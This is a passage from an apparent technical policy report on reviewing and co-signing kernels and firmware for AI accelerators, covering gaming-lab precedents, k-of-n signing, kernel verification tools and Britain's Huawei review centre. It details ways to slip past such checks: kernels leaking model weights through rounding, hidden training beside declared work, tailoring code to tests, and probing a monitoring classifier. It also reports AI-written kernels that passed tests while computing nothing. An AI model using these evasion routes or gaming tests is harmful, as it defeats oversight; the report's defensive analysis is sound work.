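This inspection happens after the fact, so a casino could run altered software between visits, at the risk of losing its licence. GLI calls the comparison cumbersome and slow when an inspector has many machines to check, and a data centre may have 100,000 accelerators. The Board's *Associated Equipment Submission Instructions* (2026) still list a SHA-1 signature document, although cryptographers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. A dishonest submitter who could do this with two working programs could get the harmless one approved and install the other. An admission check should use SHA-256 or something stronger.

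The manufacturer pays for the testing and also pays approval fees to the state (CasinoVendors, *Gaming labs ready as Net poker nears*). Nevada Revised Statutes (2022) let the Board charge manufacturers and laboratories an inspection fee of up to the actual cost of the inspection. Before the change to private laboratories, 10% to 15% of the equipment sent to the state's own laboratory failed. It would be useful to know whether private laboratories fail a similar share, because they depend on manufacturers for income and so have a reason to be lenient. Public figures for the number of programs Nevada approves each year are hard to find, so it is unclear how many programs its method could handle.

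### Who could review code for accelerators

No candidate does well on every count. The ratings below are judgements based on these two systems and on the incentives involved.

| Candidate | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Access to source | Acceptability to rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Best for its own firmware and libraries | Judges its own code and competitors' kernels | Full for its own code, poor for laboratories' code | Low outside its home country |
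| National agency | Strong on security, probably weaker on kernels | May want to keep flaws for espionage | Can compel it by law | Low, except among allies |
| Accredited private laboratories | Can specialise | Submitters pay them | By contract | Moderate, if each state can accredit its own |
| Industry consortium | Broad, drawn from members | Members judge rivals | Good for open source only | Depends on the members |
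| International body | Has to recruit it | Mostly political | Firms and states may resist | Highest |

Vendors are hard to leave out of firmware review and signing, because they wrote the firmware and already sign it. They are a more awkward choice for kernels, because Nvidia would be reviewing libraries that compete with its own, and a laboratory that designs its own chips might not want to show Nvidia its fastest routines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips.

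A national agency has the legal power to see source code and could hire reviewers with security clearances, but other governments have reason to distrust it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the flexHEG study, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. If an agency's review missed a flaw, a foreign government would similarly worry that the agency had missed it on purpose.

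Private laboratories look like the most practical reviewers for large volumes, because a regulator can register several and drop one that performs badly. A laboratory could still lose business by being strict. A regulator could reduce this pressure to be lenient by assigning submissions itself and paying the laboratories from a common fund, which Nevada doesn't do.

An international body would be more useful as a signer than as a reviewer. It would struggle to hire enough kernel specialists, and laboratories would be reluctant to send their code to an organisation with staff from rival countries. But it could set the standard, choose which laboratories to trust and hold one of several keys.

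### Requiring several signatures

If no single body is trustworthy enough to sign alone, the check can demand signatures from several. Petrie and Aarne wrote out such a rule as pseudocode for updates to the guarantee processor's firmware. The processor stores a list of *n* authorised signers with their public keys, and a required number of signatures, *k*. When it receives a new image with a set of signatures, it does the following:

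1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the image.
2. It takes the signatures one at a time and skips any whose signer is not on the list.
3. It skips any signer it has already counted.
4. It uses the signer's public key to verify the signature over the hash, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the image as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, it refuses.

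Suppose at least three of five signers, A to E, must approve an image. One arrives with two signatures from A, one from B and one from an unlisted party. The processor counts A and B once each and refuses the image. If D adds a signature, the count reaches three and the processor accepts the image, even if C and E object, because the rule counts only approvals.

If an image needs signatures from *k* of *n* signers, *k* dishonest or compromised signers can pass a bad image, and *n* − *k* + 1 signers can block an image by refusing to sign. For a fixed *n*, raising *k* by one means that passing a bad image takes one more such signer, but blocking an image takes one fewer.

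| Signatures required out of five | Signers needed to pass a bad image | Signers needed to block an image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If approval requires three of five signatures, two signers can lose their keys or refuse to sign without stopping approvals, and two corrupt signers can't approve anything on their own. If each signer independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three were compromised would be about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer.

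Signers may not fail independently. They might all keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module, or all rely on one laboratory's report without reading the code. One flaw or one corrupt reviewer could then be enough to pass a bad image, however many signatures are required. Signers should also compute the hash themselves from the file the reviewer examined, because signers who receive only a hash cannot tell what they are endorsing.

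Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, because a faulty replacement could switch off every rule at once. Such updates should be rare, so a slow procedure is acceptable. Changing a parameter within an agreed range might take a smaller majority, because it can do less damage and may be needed often.

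An update can also change who may sign future updates, or how many signatures those updates need. If three of five signers could do this, they could remove the other two and lower the threshold to one. Such changes should therefore require more signatures than any other update.

Kernels are the extreme case of frequent, routine changes. At 2,000 binaries a day, a three-signature rule would require 6,000 signatures a day, compared with 900 a year for firmware. Computers can easily produce that many, but no group of officials could consider each one. The signers would have to sign long lists that someone else had reviewed, or certify keys for vendors and laboratories to use themselves.

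### Signatures from rival states

Aarne and Petrie propose stricter rules for international use. The signers would be a small set of "approvers", each a major state or a bloc of states, and all of them would have to sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could form a bloc and act as one approver. Each firmware version would expire after a period such as three months, so that no owner could keep operating under old rules indefinitely.

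If each version expires and its replacement needs every approver's signature, any one approver could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority of approvers, extend the life of the current version, while still requiring unanimity to change the rules.

Aarne and Petrie point out that if an extension needs a majority of three approvers, two could threaten to withhold it unless the third met their demands. If the number needed is too low, a few approvers could publicly agree to a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of their own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't issue two conflicting approvals for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

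Unanimity also means that the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can be. The alternative is to let states vote, possibly with unequal votes, and require a majority or supermajority. Other states could then combine against a major state, for example by throttling a type of chip that it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change. They put this at *n* − *k* votes, which is one too few. With five votes (*n*) and a threshold of three (*k*), a state with two votes can't stop the holders of the other three from passing an update.

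These proposals concern firmware and rules and would work badly for kernels. A rule change usually restricts what owners can do, so a state wants to be able to stop it. A kernel approval permits something, and a state with a veto could hold up a rival's faster kernel for months without giving a reason. States would probably do better to agree on the review standard unanimously and let reviewers approve individual kernels under a lower threshold.

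### Custody of the root key

Whoever controls the root key controls everything beneath it, even if that key almost never signs an individual kernel. Microsoft's handling of its PC keys shows how much can depend on the custodian's timetable. McIntyre explains that the certificate for signing shim dated from 2011 and expired in June 2026. Microsoft generated a replacement in 2023 but didn't start signing third-party software with it until October 2025. By then, some new PCs had shipped with only the new certificate and couldn't start Linux versions whose shims had only the old signature. Older PCs without the new certificate couldn't start versions whose shims had only the new one. Debian and others solved both problems by attaching both signatures to one shim, which was possible only because Microsoft kept signing with the old key until its certificate expired.

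Existing PCs kept working after the expiry because, under the firmware standard, the check should ignore a certificate's dates. An accelerator check that enforced those dates would have refused every kernel and firmware image signed with the old key on the day its certificate expired. A custodian could avoid this by putting the new key on devices years before the old certificate expires. McIntyre says the usual rule of thumb is to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life.

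With a *k*-of-*n* rule, the device trusts a list of public keys and a threshold, so an attacker has no single root key to steal but could still tamper with the list. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the factory writes the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. A factory that substituted its own keys could later approve anything on those chips without the approvers. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body oversee production to ensure that new devices are configured correctly. The approvers could also read the key list back from a random sample of finished chips before they leave the factory.

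## Reviewing a kernel: what automated checks and human readers can establish

A reviewer's approval of a kernel may mean only that a known company built the binary, or it may mean that someone has proved what the kernel does on every input. The table lists five claims a reviewer could make, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A known party built the binary | A valid digital signature | Anything in the code |
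| The binary matches its source | A reproducible build, in which someone else compiles the source and gets the same binary | The source, or a flaw that the compiler adds |
| The kernel stays within its assigned memory | An analysis of every memory access it could make | Wrong results, or leaks through memory it may write to |
| The kernel computes the declared operation | Tests against a trusted version, or a proof that the two agree | Rounding, or inputs that the tests or proof leave out |
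| The kernel obeys a rule about its use | Evidence about the whole workload | Evidence that the owner has falsified |

If a tool proves a claim about the binary itself, reviewers can rely on that claim without checking which source or compiler produced the binary.

Ordinary GPU software doesn't establish even the weakest claim. *WarpGuard* (2026) points out that the software that launches kernels never verifies that it sends the GPU the intended image. Programmers typically write kernels in C or C++, where a memory error can let an attacker redirect execution inside the GPU, so even an honest vendor's kernels need to be checked for memory errors.

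### How Honeycomb validates a binary

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets several programs that distrust one another share an AMD GPU. Before loading a compiled kernel, a validator works out every memory access the kernel could make and admits it only if all of them fall in permitted regions. The validator reads machine code rather than source because, in the paper's threat model, the attacker controls the compiler, the operating system and the drivers. The validator has about 12,300 lines of code, and using it removes the need to trust about two million lines of compiler tools.

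The developer submits the binary with a set of preconditions, which are limits on the kernel's arguments, such as the size of a matrix or where a buffer starts. The validator then does the following:

1. It decodes the machine instructions and reconstructs the paths that execution can take and the way values pass between registers.
2. For each instruction that touches memory, it derives a formula for the address in terms of the thread's number, its block's number and the kernel's arguments.
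3. It puts the limits from the preconditions into the formula and computes the range of possible addresses.
4. It refuses the kernel unless the range lies in a region where that kind of access is allowed.

Mai and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that fills a buffer with one value. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes at the address *base* + 4 × (256 × *block* + *thread*). The sum in parentheses is at most 32,767, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after *base*. The precondition requires the buffer to start at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the program's private memory. The validator has therefore shown, without running the kernel, that none of its 32,768 threads can write past the top.

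A kernel that passes Honeycomb's checks never reads a register that it hasn't set, which might hold another program's data. It accesses memory only in the permitted regions and jumps only to valid instructions in its own code. Honeycomb keeps the code and arguments in read-only memory so that a kernel can't rewrite itself after passing, and it compares the actual arguments with the preconditions at every launch.

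The validator never passes an unsafe memory access, but it can't prove that every safe access is safe. It does best on the kernels that matter most to AI, because matrix multiplications and operations on one element at a time follow regular patterns. The team ran two trained models for inference, ResNet18 and BERT, and neither needed any changes to its kernels. The validator can't handle an address that depends on a value the kernel reads from memory, as when one array holds positions in another, so the developer has to add a run-time check. Training a small GPT model needed 44 of these checks because it involved sorting, and nine of 19 scientific programs needed them too. The validator rejects kernels that modify themselves or compute the destination of a jump while running. Developers sometimes also had to rewrite the source to undo a compiler optimisation that had put an address calculation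 into a form the validator didn't recognise.

Validating each of 149 kernels took at most about 30 milliseconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instructions. At 30 milliseconds each, one machine could validate a day's 2,000 new binaries in the worked example in about a minute, and all 60,000 approved binaries in about half an hour. Very large kernels, like the FlashAttention kernels that average 110,000 instructions, would take longer.

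Programs took between 0.89 and 1.27 times as long as normal, with a slowdown of 2% for BERT and none for training the small GPT model. A single run-time check slowed one simulation by 19%, but moving it out of the inner loop removed the slowdown. Launching a kernel that does nothing took 25 microseconds instead of 13. At 2,500 launches a second, that would add about 30 milliseconds of launch work to every second, which is tolerable for most jobs. The team found it harder to make PyTorch load the validated kernels than to write the preconditions, although a matrix multiplication kernel needs about 30 of them.

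Honeycomb's proof falls short of what an approval body would want. The prototype ran on a consumer graphics card, and the proof did not cover timing leaks. Honeycomb also separates programs from one another, but a laboratory's weights and outputs normally belong to the same program, so a kernel that copied weights into an output buffer would pass. An approval body could set narrower memory regions that let a kernel read the weights but write only to its output, but the kernel could still leak the weights through that output.

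### Checking timing as well as memory

Honeycomb does not check the order in which threads use memory. Fast kernels on recent Nvidia GPUs have some groups of threads load data while others do arithmetic, and much of this work continues in the background after a thread has requested it. If the programmer leaves out a wait, the kernel may read a result before it is ready, and whether its answer is right then depends on timing.

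*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) checks kernels in PTX, Nvidia's intermediate assembly language, for conflicting memory accesses that nothing puts in order. The tool first proves that the kernel's waits have the same effect whatever the timing, which lets it search a single graph of which operations must come before which. If it finds no such accesses, the kernel's output depends only on its input. The tool can then write the output as a formula and compare it with the formula for a trusted reference.

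The team ran SentryWard on 189 kernel configurations from 12 widely used libraries and compilers. It verified 105 and flagged 64, and a successful verification took a median of 14.9 seconds. Developers of four of the projects, including vLLM and Nvidia's CUTLASS, have since fixed problems it found. One flagged kernel, from the FlashMLA library, had passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the team added a delay at the critical point, 637 of those tests gave wrong outputs.

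A flagged kernel doesn't always compile to a faulty binary. One CUTLASS kernel lacked a wait in its source, but the current compiler inserts that wait, so the fix left the compiled code unchanged. SentryWard verifies a kernel for only one set of tensor sizes at a time, and it could not handle 17 configurations whose control flow depends on the data. Because it reads PTX, it doesn't check the translation from PTX to machine code, which reviewers have to trust. Honeycomb avoids that gap but proves much less.

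### Does the kernel compute what its label says?

Developers usually check a kernel's correctness by running it on random inputs and comparing the output with that of a trusted version. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists ways a kernel can pass one such test and still be wrong. The kernel may fail on extreme values or at another tensor size, give different answers on different runs, or use undisclosed low-precision arithmetic. The paper's verifier applies twelve separate checks and generates its test inputs from a fixed seed so that the verdict doesn't depend on chance. An approval body would have to keep the seed secret until the kernel was submitted, or a dishonest submitter could tailor the kernel to the test.

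Rounding makes the comparison harder. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. Fast kernels usually reorder additions, so testers accept small differences. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, had an AI model write 100 optimised kernels, all of which passed a standard benchmark's tests, including two that contained no computation.

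RESOLVE replaces the tolerance with a proof, in three stages:

- It runs the compiled kernel repeatedly, with artificial delays, and compares all of memory after each run. Any difference between runs on the same input means that timing affects the result.
- An AI agent rewrites both the kernel and the reference as simpler programs with as little parallelism as possible. Each simple program must match its original in every bit on every test input.
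- Agents translate the simple programs into a language made for proofs and try to prove that both compute the same mathematical function, ignoring rounding.

Eleven of the 14 kernels that the team took through all three stages passed. Two of the others used instructions that the proof language didn't yet cover. The third replaced an exponential with an approximation, which may be good in practice but isn't the same function. A typical kernel took nearly two and a half hours, most of it spent on the proof.

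The team also planted 143 synchronisation faults, and the repeated runs caught 92. Of the 51 missed faults, 28 never changed the final result and three were in code that never ran. The other 20 were conflicts within a single group of 32 threads, which the tool cannot separate by adding delays.

For an approval body, the weak point is that the link between the binary and the proof rests on tests. If a kernel misbehaved only when its input contained a particular 32-bit pattern, random tests would almost certainly miss it, and the simplified program could omit the misbehaviour and still match the kernel on every test.

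### Proofs with help from AI

In RESOLVE, AI agents do the laborious writing, and tests or a proof checker determine whether their work is accepted. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026), a project by Nvidia and Stanford that shares a researcher with Honeycomb, divides the work the same way to check memory and thread safety. A language model reads the CUDA source and adds annotations stating what must be true before launch and which thread may use which memory. Another program strips out the annotations and confirms that the remaining code matches the original byte for byte. VerCors, a conventional verifier, then tries to prove that the kernel is safe. If it fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to 12 times.

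A wrong loop annotation does no harm, because it makes the proof fail. Preconditions are riskier, because the proof holds only when they are true, and a model could write conditions that no real launch meets. Either a person has to read them or the system has to test them at each launch, as Honeycomb does.

KernelArmor, run on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels, proved 11.4% of the programs safe, reported potential bugs in 78.6% and reached no conclusion on the rest. If approval required a proof, most submissions would be rejected at these rates, but the rates depend heavily on the kind of code. KernelArmor verified 25 of 28 production-grade programs but only 48 of 648 from a collection of generated kernels.

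Many of the reported bugs also occur only with extreme inputs. Integer overflow was the main finding in 53% of the flagged programs. One pooling kernel multiplies a batch index by the number of channels, and with a batch index of 65,536 and 32,768 channels, the product is one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. An approval body could approve such a kernel with a limit on tensor sizes and have the admission check enforce the limit at launch. Honeycomb makes 41 comparisons of this kind for one matrix multiplication in about 0.04 microseconds.

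Benchmarks with planted faults show more clearly how often the method misses faults. KernelArmor found all 56 memory errors in one set, while Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer, which checks kernels as they run, found 20. In a set of 23 timing conflicts, KernelArmor found all 14 that arise within a single kernel launch. It missed the nine that involve several kernels, several GPUs or the host, which it isn't designed to analyse. It raised no false alarms on four sound kernels, but that is a very small test, which a tool that wrongly flagged half of all sound kernels would pass about one time in 16.

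The bugs in these benchmarks are accidental, but an approval body would also worry about functions hidden on purpose. A kernel can be free of memory errors and timing conflicts and still do something not listed on its label, so KernelArmor's detection rates are weak evidence of how well it would find hidden functions.

Checking kernels during development makes them only slightly slower. Chatterjee and colleagues had an AI agent optimise 11 operations, seven times each. When the agent could keep only kernels verified by KernelArmor, all 77 runs ended with one, and these kernels were on average 99% as fast as those from unrestricted runs. Only 12 of the unrestricted runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could verify. The median check took 12 minutes, and the model cost about $2.26 per kernel. The explanation for a refusal also mattered. At first the agent avoided Nvidia's matrix library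 because it wrongly assumed that the verifier couldn't handle it, and its kernels were only about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised this to 21.5 times.

Petrie and Aarne propose a looser use of AI, in which a local language model would classify workloads by reading logs of the kernels that ran. Because the model runs locally, the owner gets some assurance that no data leaves the building. An upgraded model can also reread old logs, so an owner who wants to avoid detection has to evade future models as well. But nothing checks the model's classifications, and an owner who can query the model could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Petrie and Aarne say that researchers still need to build a collection of permitted and forbidden workloads to test the idea.

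### What is left for human readers

Nobody can usefully read 110,000 machine instructions, and at 2,000 new binaries a day a human team would have too much to read even in source code. The proof tools give people something much shorter to read, the statement of what the tool proved. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues checked by hand that each specification in their study determined the output exactly. A specification saying only that the kernel finishes without a memory error would let two quite different kernels pass as equivalent.

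Human reviewers can also ask why a piece of code exists. An experienced kernel developer would probably ask what an odd calculation was for, whereas a proof tool would not flag it if it didn't affect the property being proved. Reviewers need the source code to do this, and a laboratory may be reluctant to share it.

### Rice's theorem and restricted languages

Every tool described above fails on some kernels. Better engineering can reduce the number, but not to zero for programs in general. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

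No tool can always tell whether a program will leak data. For any program P that never leaks, one can write a new program that runs P to the end and then leaks, so the new program leaks exactly when P finishes. A tool that could always detect leaks could therefore tell whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in general.

The theorem therefore rules out an automatic reviewer that accepts every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always gives an answer. An automatic reviewer can still work by accepting only programs it can prove safe and rejecting all others, including some safe ones. Honeycomb's validator does this.

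Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much the theorem matters for accelerators, but the evidence from these tools suggests it matters fairly little. The difficulty comes from programs that may loop for an unknown time, whereas most AI kernels work on tensors of known size, so their loops have known lengths. This lets SentryWard write each loop out in full. Honeycomb relies on addresses that follow simple formulas. If a language allowed only such loops and addresses, a tool could settle questions about memory for any kernel written in it, given enough time.

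Developers would lose some freedom in return. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use the data to choose which few of many sub-networks process each piece of text. Such a language would need a special operation for this, or kernels that did it would need a slower review.

### Declaring the operation and checking the result

Another way to avoid judging arbitrary code is to check the kernel's output. The flexHEG declarations work this way, because the guarantee processor recomputes a sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne expect that a fixed library of permitted operations could be fairly small, because accelerators are specialised. Each entry would define the mathematics and the data format, but wouldn't have to specify how the kernel does the work. A laboratory could then run its own secret, unreviewed matrix multiplication kernel, as long as its results were correct.

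Checking one entry in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by recomputing it takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the whole product. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding a false entry, 299 checks are enough if 1% of the entries are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Small rounding differences would have to count as correct, which leaves some room for cheating.

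Recomputing a result doesn't show that the kernel did nothing else. A kernel could multiply the matrices correctly, so that every sampled entry is right, and also copy the weights somewhere. Declarations would therefore work best with a memory check like Honeycomb's.

A developer can declare a whole computation in advance or declare each operation as it happens. Declaring in advance suits a fixed number of steps through an ordinary network, but not a mixture-of-experts model, whose routing isn't known until the data arrives. Declaring during the run avoids both that problem and the limits set by Rice's theorem, because the log records what happened and nobody has to predict it. But the log could be very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator launches 10 kernels a second and logs one kilobyte for each, which comes to one gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. At 2,500 launches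 a second, it would be 250 gigabytes a second, so the devices would have to summarise the log as they went.

### Permitted and forbidden training use the same multiplication

The main objection to kernel approval is that a matrix multiplication looks the same in permitted and forbidden training. The objection is correct for a cap on the size of a training run, since one approved routine serves models of any size.

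Approving only the kernels needed to run finished models would probably not stop a determined owner from training models on an accelerator. Training needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, and libraries such as FlashAttention have separate kernels for it that an approval body could leave off the list. However, if a layer computes *Y* = *XW* from inputs *X* and weights *W*, the adjustment to *W* depends on the product of *X*, with its rows and columns swapped, and the error signal passed back from later layers. The owner could compute that product with the approved matrix multiplication kernel. Training without the backward-pass kernels would be slower and more awkward.

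Evidence from outside the kernel can do better than review at detecting hidden training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current a GPU drew while idle, training and running models. A monitor that knew only the declared work detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training shared the GPU with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an operator would need a way to combine or filter them. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the owner secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can miss later training.

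The objection doesn't affect the claims about memory and correct results, and a laboratory protecting its weights mostly needs those. Even if those claims hold, an owner or intruder can combine separately approved kernels in ways nobody approved.

### One kernel from submission to decision

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tested a kernel that a developer might realistically submit for review. It fuses three steps of a language model's feed-forward block (two large multiplications and the function that combines them) and runs up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's version. A dishonest employee could alter such a kernel so that the last digits of its results encode pieces of the model's weights, and an accomplice who saw enough outputs could reconstruct them.

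The signature check would reject a binary from an unknown builder or one altered in transit. This binary comes from the laboratory's own build system, so it passes. A rebuild would reject a binary that didn't match the submitted source, but here the leak is in the source.

A Honeycomb-style memory validator would reject a kernel that wrote outside its output buffer. The leaking kernel stays within the buffer, and its job already requires it to read the weights and write the outputs. A timing check would catch a missing wait, but the leaking kernel gives the same output every time. Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer reported nothing on the versions without the leak, and the leak should not trigger a report either.

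Tests against the reference would reject a kernel with badly wrong answers. However, none of the three honest versions of this kernel matched PyTorch bit for bit, because fusing the steps changes the order of the additions. Testers therefore have to allow small differences, which can conceal the leak.

A proof of equivalence is more likely to catch the leak. If the leak works by adding a small number that depends on the weights, the kernel's formula differs from the reference and the proof fails. If the leak starts only when a particular input appears, RESOLVE could miss it for the reason given above. SentryWard analyses every input of the given size, so it should either find a different formula or report that it can't handle the branch.

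A subtler leak can also pass the proof. The kernel could use one bit of the weights to choose between computing (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*). The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point, with *a* = 100,000,000, *b* = −100,000,000 and *c* = 1, the first gives 1 and the second 0. Differences in a real model would usually be much smaller, but they would still carry information. RESOLVE and SentryWard both use exact arithmetic, so they would treat the two sums as the same.

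A human reader with the source might well catch this, because there is no good reason to base the order of an addition on a weight. But they would have to reach that line and understand why it was strange. Requiring every kernel to match an approved version bit for bit would catch it without a reader, but would also block the legitimate kernel that gives the laboratory its speed-up.

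## Reviewing firmware and secret code without giving it away

A human reviewer with the source code might well have caught the leaking kernel, but the laboratory that wrote it may not want any outsider to read it. Chip vendors tend to be just as protective of their firmware. An approval body therefore needs ways to check whether code is acceptable while learning, and letting others learn, as little as possible about how it works.

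### What each party could lose

Firmware source code shows how a chip manages its power, memory and security keys. A competitor could copy the design, and an attacker could search the code for flaws in devices that customers already use. The vendor may also not have the right to share its suppliers' code.

A faster kernel makes it cheaper for a laboratory to train models and serve them to users, so its optimisations are worth money. A kernel tuned for one model also reveals that model's number formats, data block sizes and order of operations, and an unusual way of computing attention would be visible in the code. Even the kernel's name can reveal information, because torch.compile puts the list of fused operations in it.

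Reviewers have secrets too. A government agency may know of flaws that it hasn't yet reported, and a submitter who learns exactly what a reviewer looks for can write code to get past the review.

### What hashes and submission records reveal

A hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, but it lets anyone test a guess at them. If an approval body published the hashes it had approved for a laboratory, a rival could compile every version of an open-source kernel, hash the results and see which ones the laboratory uses. This also works for kernels that a compiler generates at run time. Twenty simple operations can form 3.2 million five-step chains. If each chain took a second to compile, 1,000 processor cores could compile them all in under an hour. Real kernels also vary in number format and compiler version, so the search would take longer, but the rival could narrow it to likely combinations.

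The usual defence is to hash the file together with a long random number, called a salt. The laboratory sends the salt to its accelerators along with the binary, and the admission check computes the same salted hash. Someone who has only the published list can no longer test guesses against it. Hand-written secret kernels need the salt less than generated ones because they are much harder to guess.

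Salting doesn't hide the rest of the record, which might include the submitter, the date, the chip type and the file size. Kernels for an unannounced chip would reveal that the chip exists. A burst of backward-pass kernels would suggest that a lab is about to train something new. Attackers could infer from an urgent firmware submission that devices still running the old version have a flaw.

An approval body could publish entries in weekly batches, leave out the chip type and add dummy entries so that every day looks alike. Hiding a burst as large as the 31,000 binaries estimated earlier for a joint cuBLAS and cuDNN release would take 31,000 entries every working day, or 7.75 million a year, which is only about 250 megabytes at 32 bytes each. But dummy entries make a public log harder to audit, because outsiders can't tell which approvals are real.

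### Britain's Huawei centre

The best-documented attempt to let a distrustful government review a vendor's secret code is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British phone companies had bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government wanted someone to check it.

Huawei owned the centre and employed its reviewers. It also paid for all of it, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013). Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee worried about "Huawei effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to take over. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts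 of interest but recommended keeping it. As employees, the reviewers could see all the code and talk to the engineers, whereas outsiders would have been restricted by Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers.

The government strengthened supervision instead. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff and chair a new Oversight Board, with Huawei as deputy chair. Outside auditors would check every year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters. All permanent staff needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence officers, which typically took six months to obtain.

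Huawei protected its source code mostly by physical means. The Independent reported that the code was kept in a secure room inside a security cage. When the centre moved in 2018, the new building had to satisfy both the government's security teams and Huawei, which accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Relying on physical security was a drawback during the 2020 lockdowns, because staff could do the core work only inside the building. The centre completed 24 product evaluations that year, down from 42 in 2019.

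The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, so it completed about one product evaluation per person per year, alongside other reports. At that rate, reviewing the 300 firmware images in the worked example would take about 280 people. The true number is probably lower, because many of those images would be small updates. But the centre had found it difficult to hire even 39 people, because few had both the skills and the background to pass vetting.

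The reviewers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that anyone on the network could reach. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led the technical work, did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. So the centre's record is good evidence that source review finds careless engineering, but weak evidence that it would find a function somebody had hidden well.

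Fixes also needed review. After the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment in 2019, the company's fix added a command that switched off some of the product's defences.

The centre normally reported each problem to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance it could delay giving Huawei the details, as it did in 2019. Under a similar arrangement, a laboratory or chip vendor would have to accept that a foreign government might learn of its flaws before it does.

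### Why the centre struggled to match source to binaries

Reviewers learn little about a device from source code unless the device runs a binary built from that source. HCSEC first tried to show such a match in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. Huawei didn't finish delivering the full source until 2017, so the centre reviewed incomplete code for years.

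The centre then tried to rebuild four pilot products. In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board could offer only "limited assurance", partly because nobody could trace the reviewed source to the programs in British networks. One of the four products could be rebuilt by then, but no phone company could deploy that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

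The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) described what was wrong with Huawei's build process:

- The virtual machines that built the software started with files left over from earlier builds.
- Some compilers gave different output from one run to the next, or changed their optimisations according to settings on the machine.
- Components with the same version number had significantly different contents.

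These problems arose even though the centre would accept a binary that differed from the released one if someone could explain the differences. A hash-based admission check would accept no differences.

By the end of 2019, HCSEC had matched eight product builds, but each had required a special project. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also counted eight for 2020. Huawei promised to make matching possible for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. Britain's four mobile operators ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base-station software, so a review of one version didn't cover the others.

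An approval body for accelerators could avoid most of this by refusing to start a review until it had rebuilt the submitted binary, which is the shim reviewers' rule. Matching the rebuilt binary to the submitted one should also be easier for a single kernel than for a whole telephone exchange. It would be hardest for large firmware packages that a vendor has assembled over many years from its own and its suppliers' code.

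HCSEC was also disrupted by American export restrictions on Huawei, which covered the centre too. After they were imposed in May 2019, some of the centre's tools arrived late or not at all. Huawei began replacing American components, which gave the centre more hardware to analyse. In July 2020 the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products, because it feared that new American rules would leave it and the centre unable to give enough assurance about them. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to escape the restrictions. An AI agreement between rival states would face the same danger if its reviewers worked for a company that one of the states could sanction.

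### Short public reports: the S.A.F.E. programme

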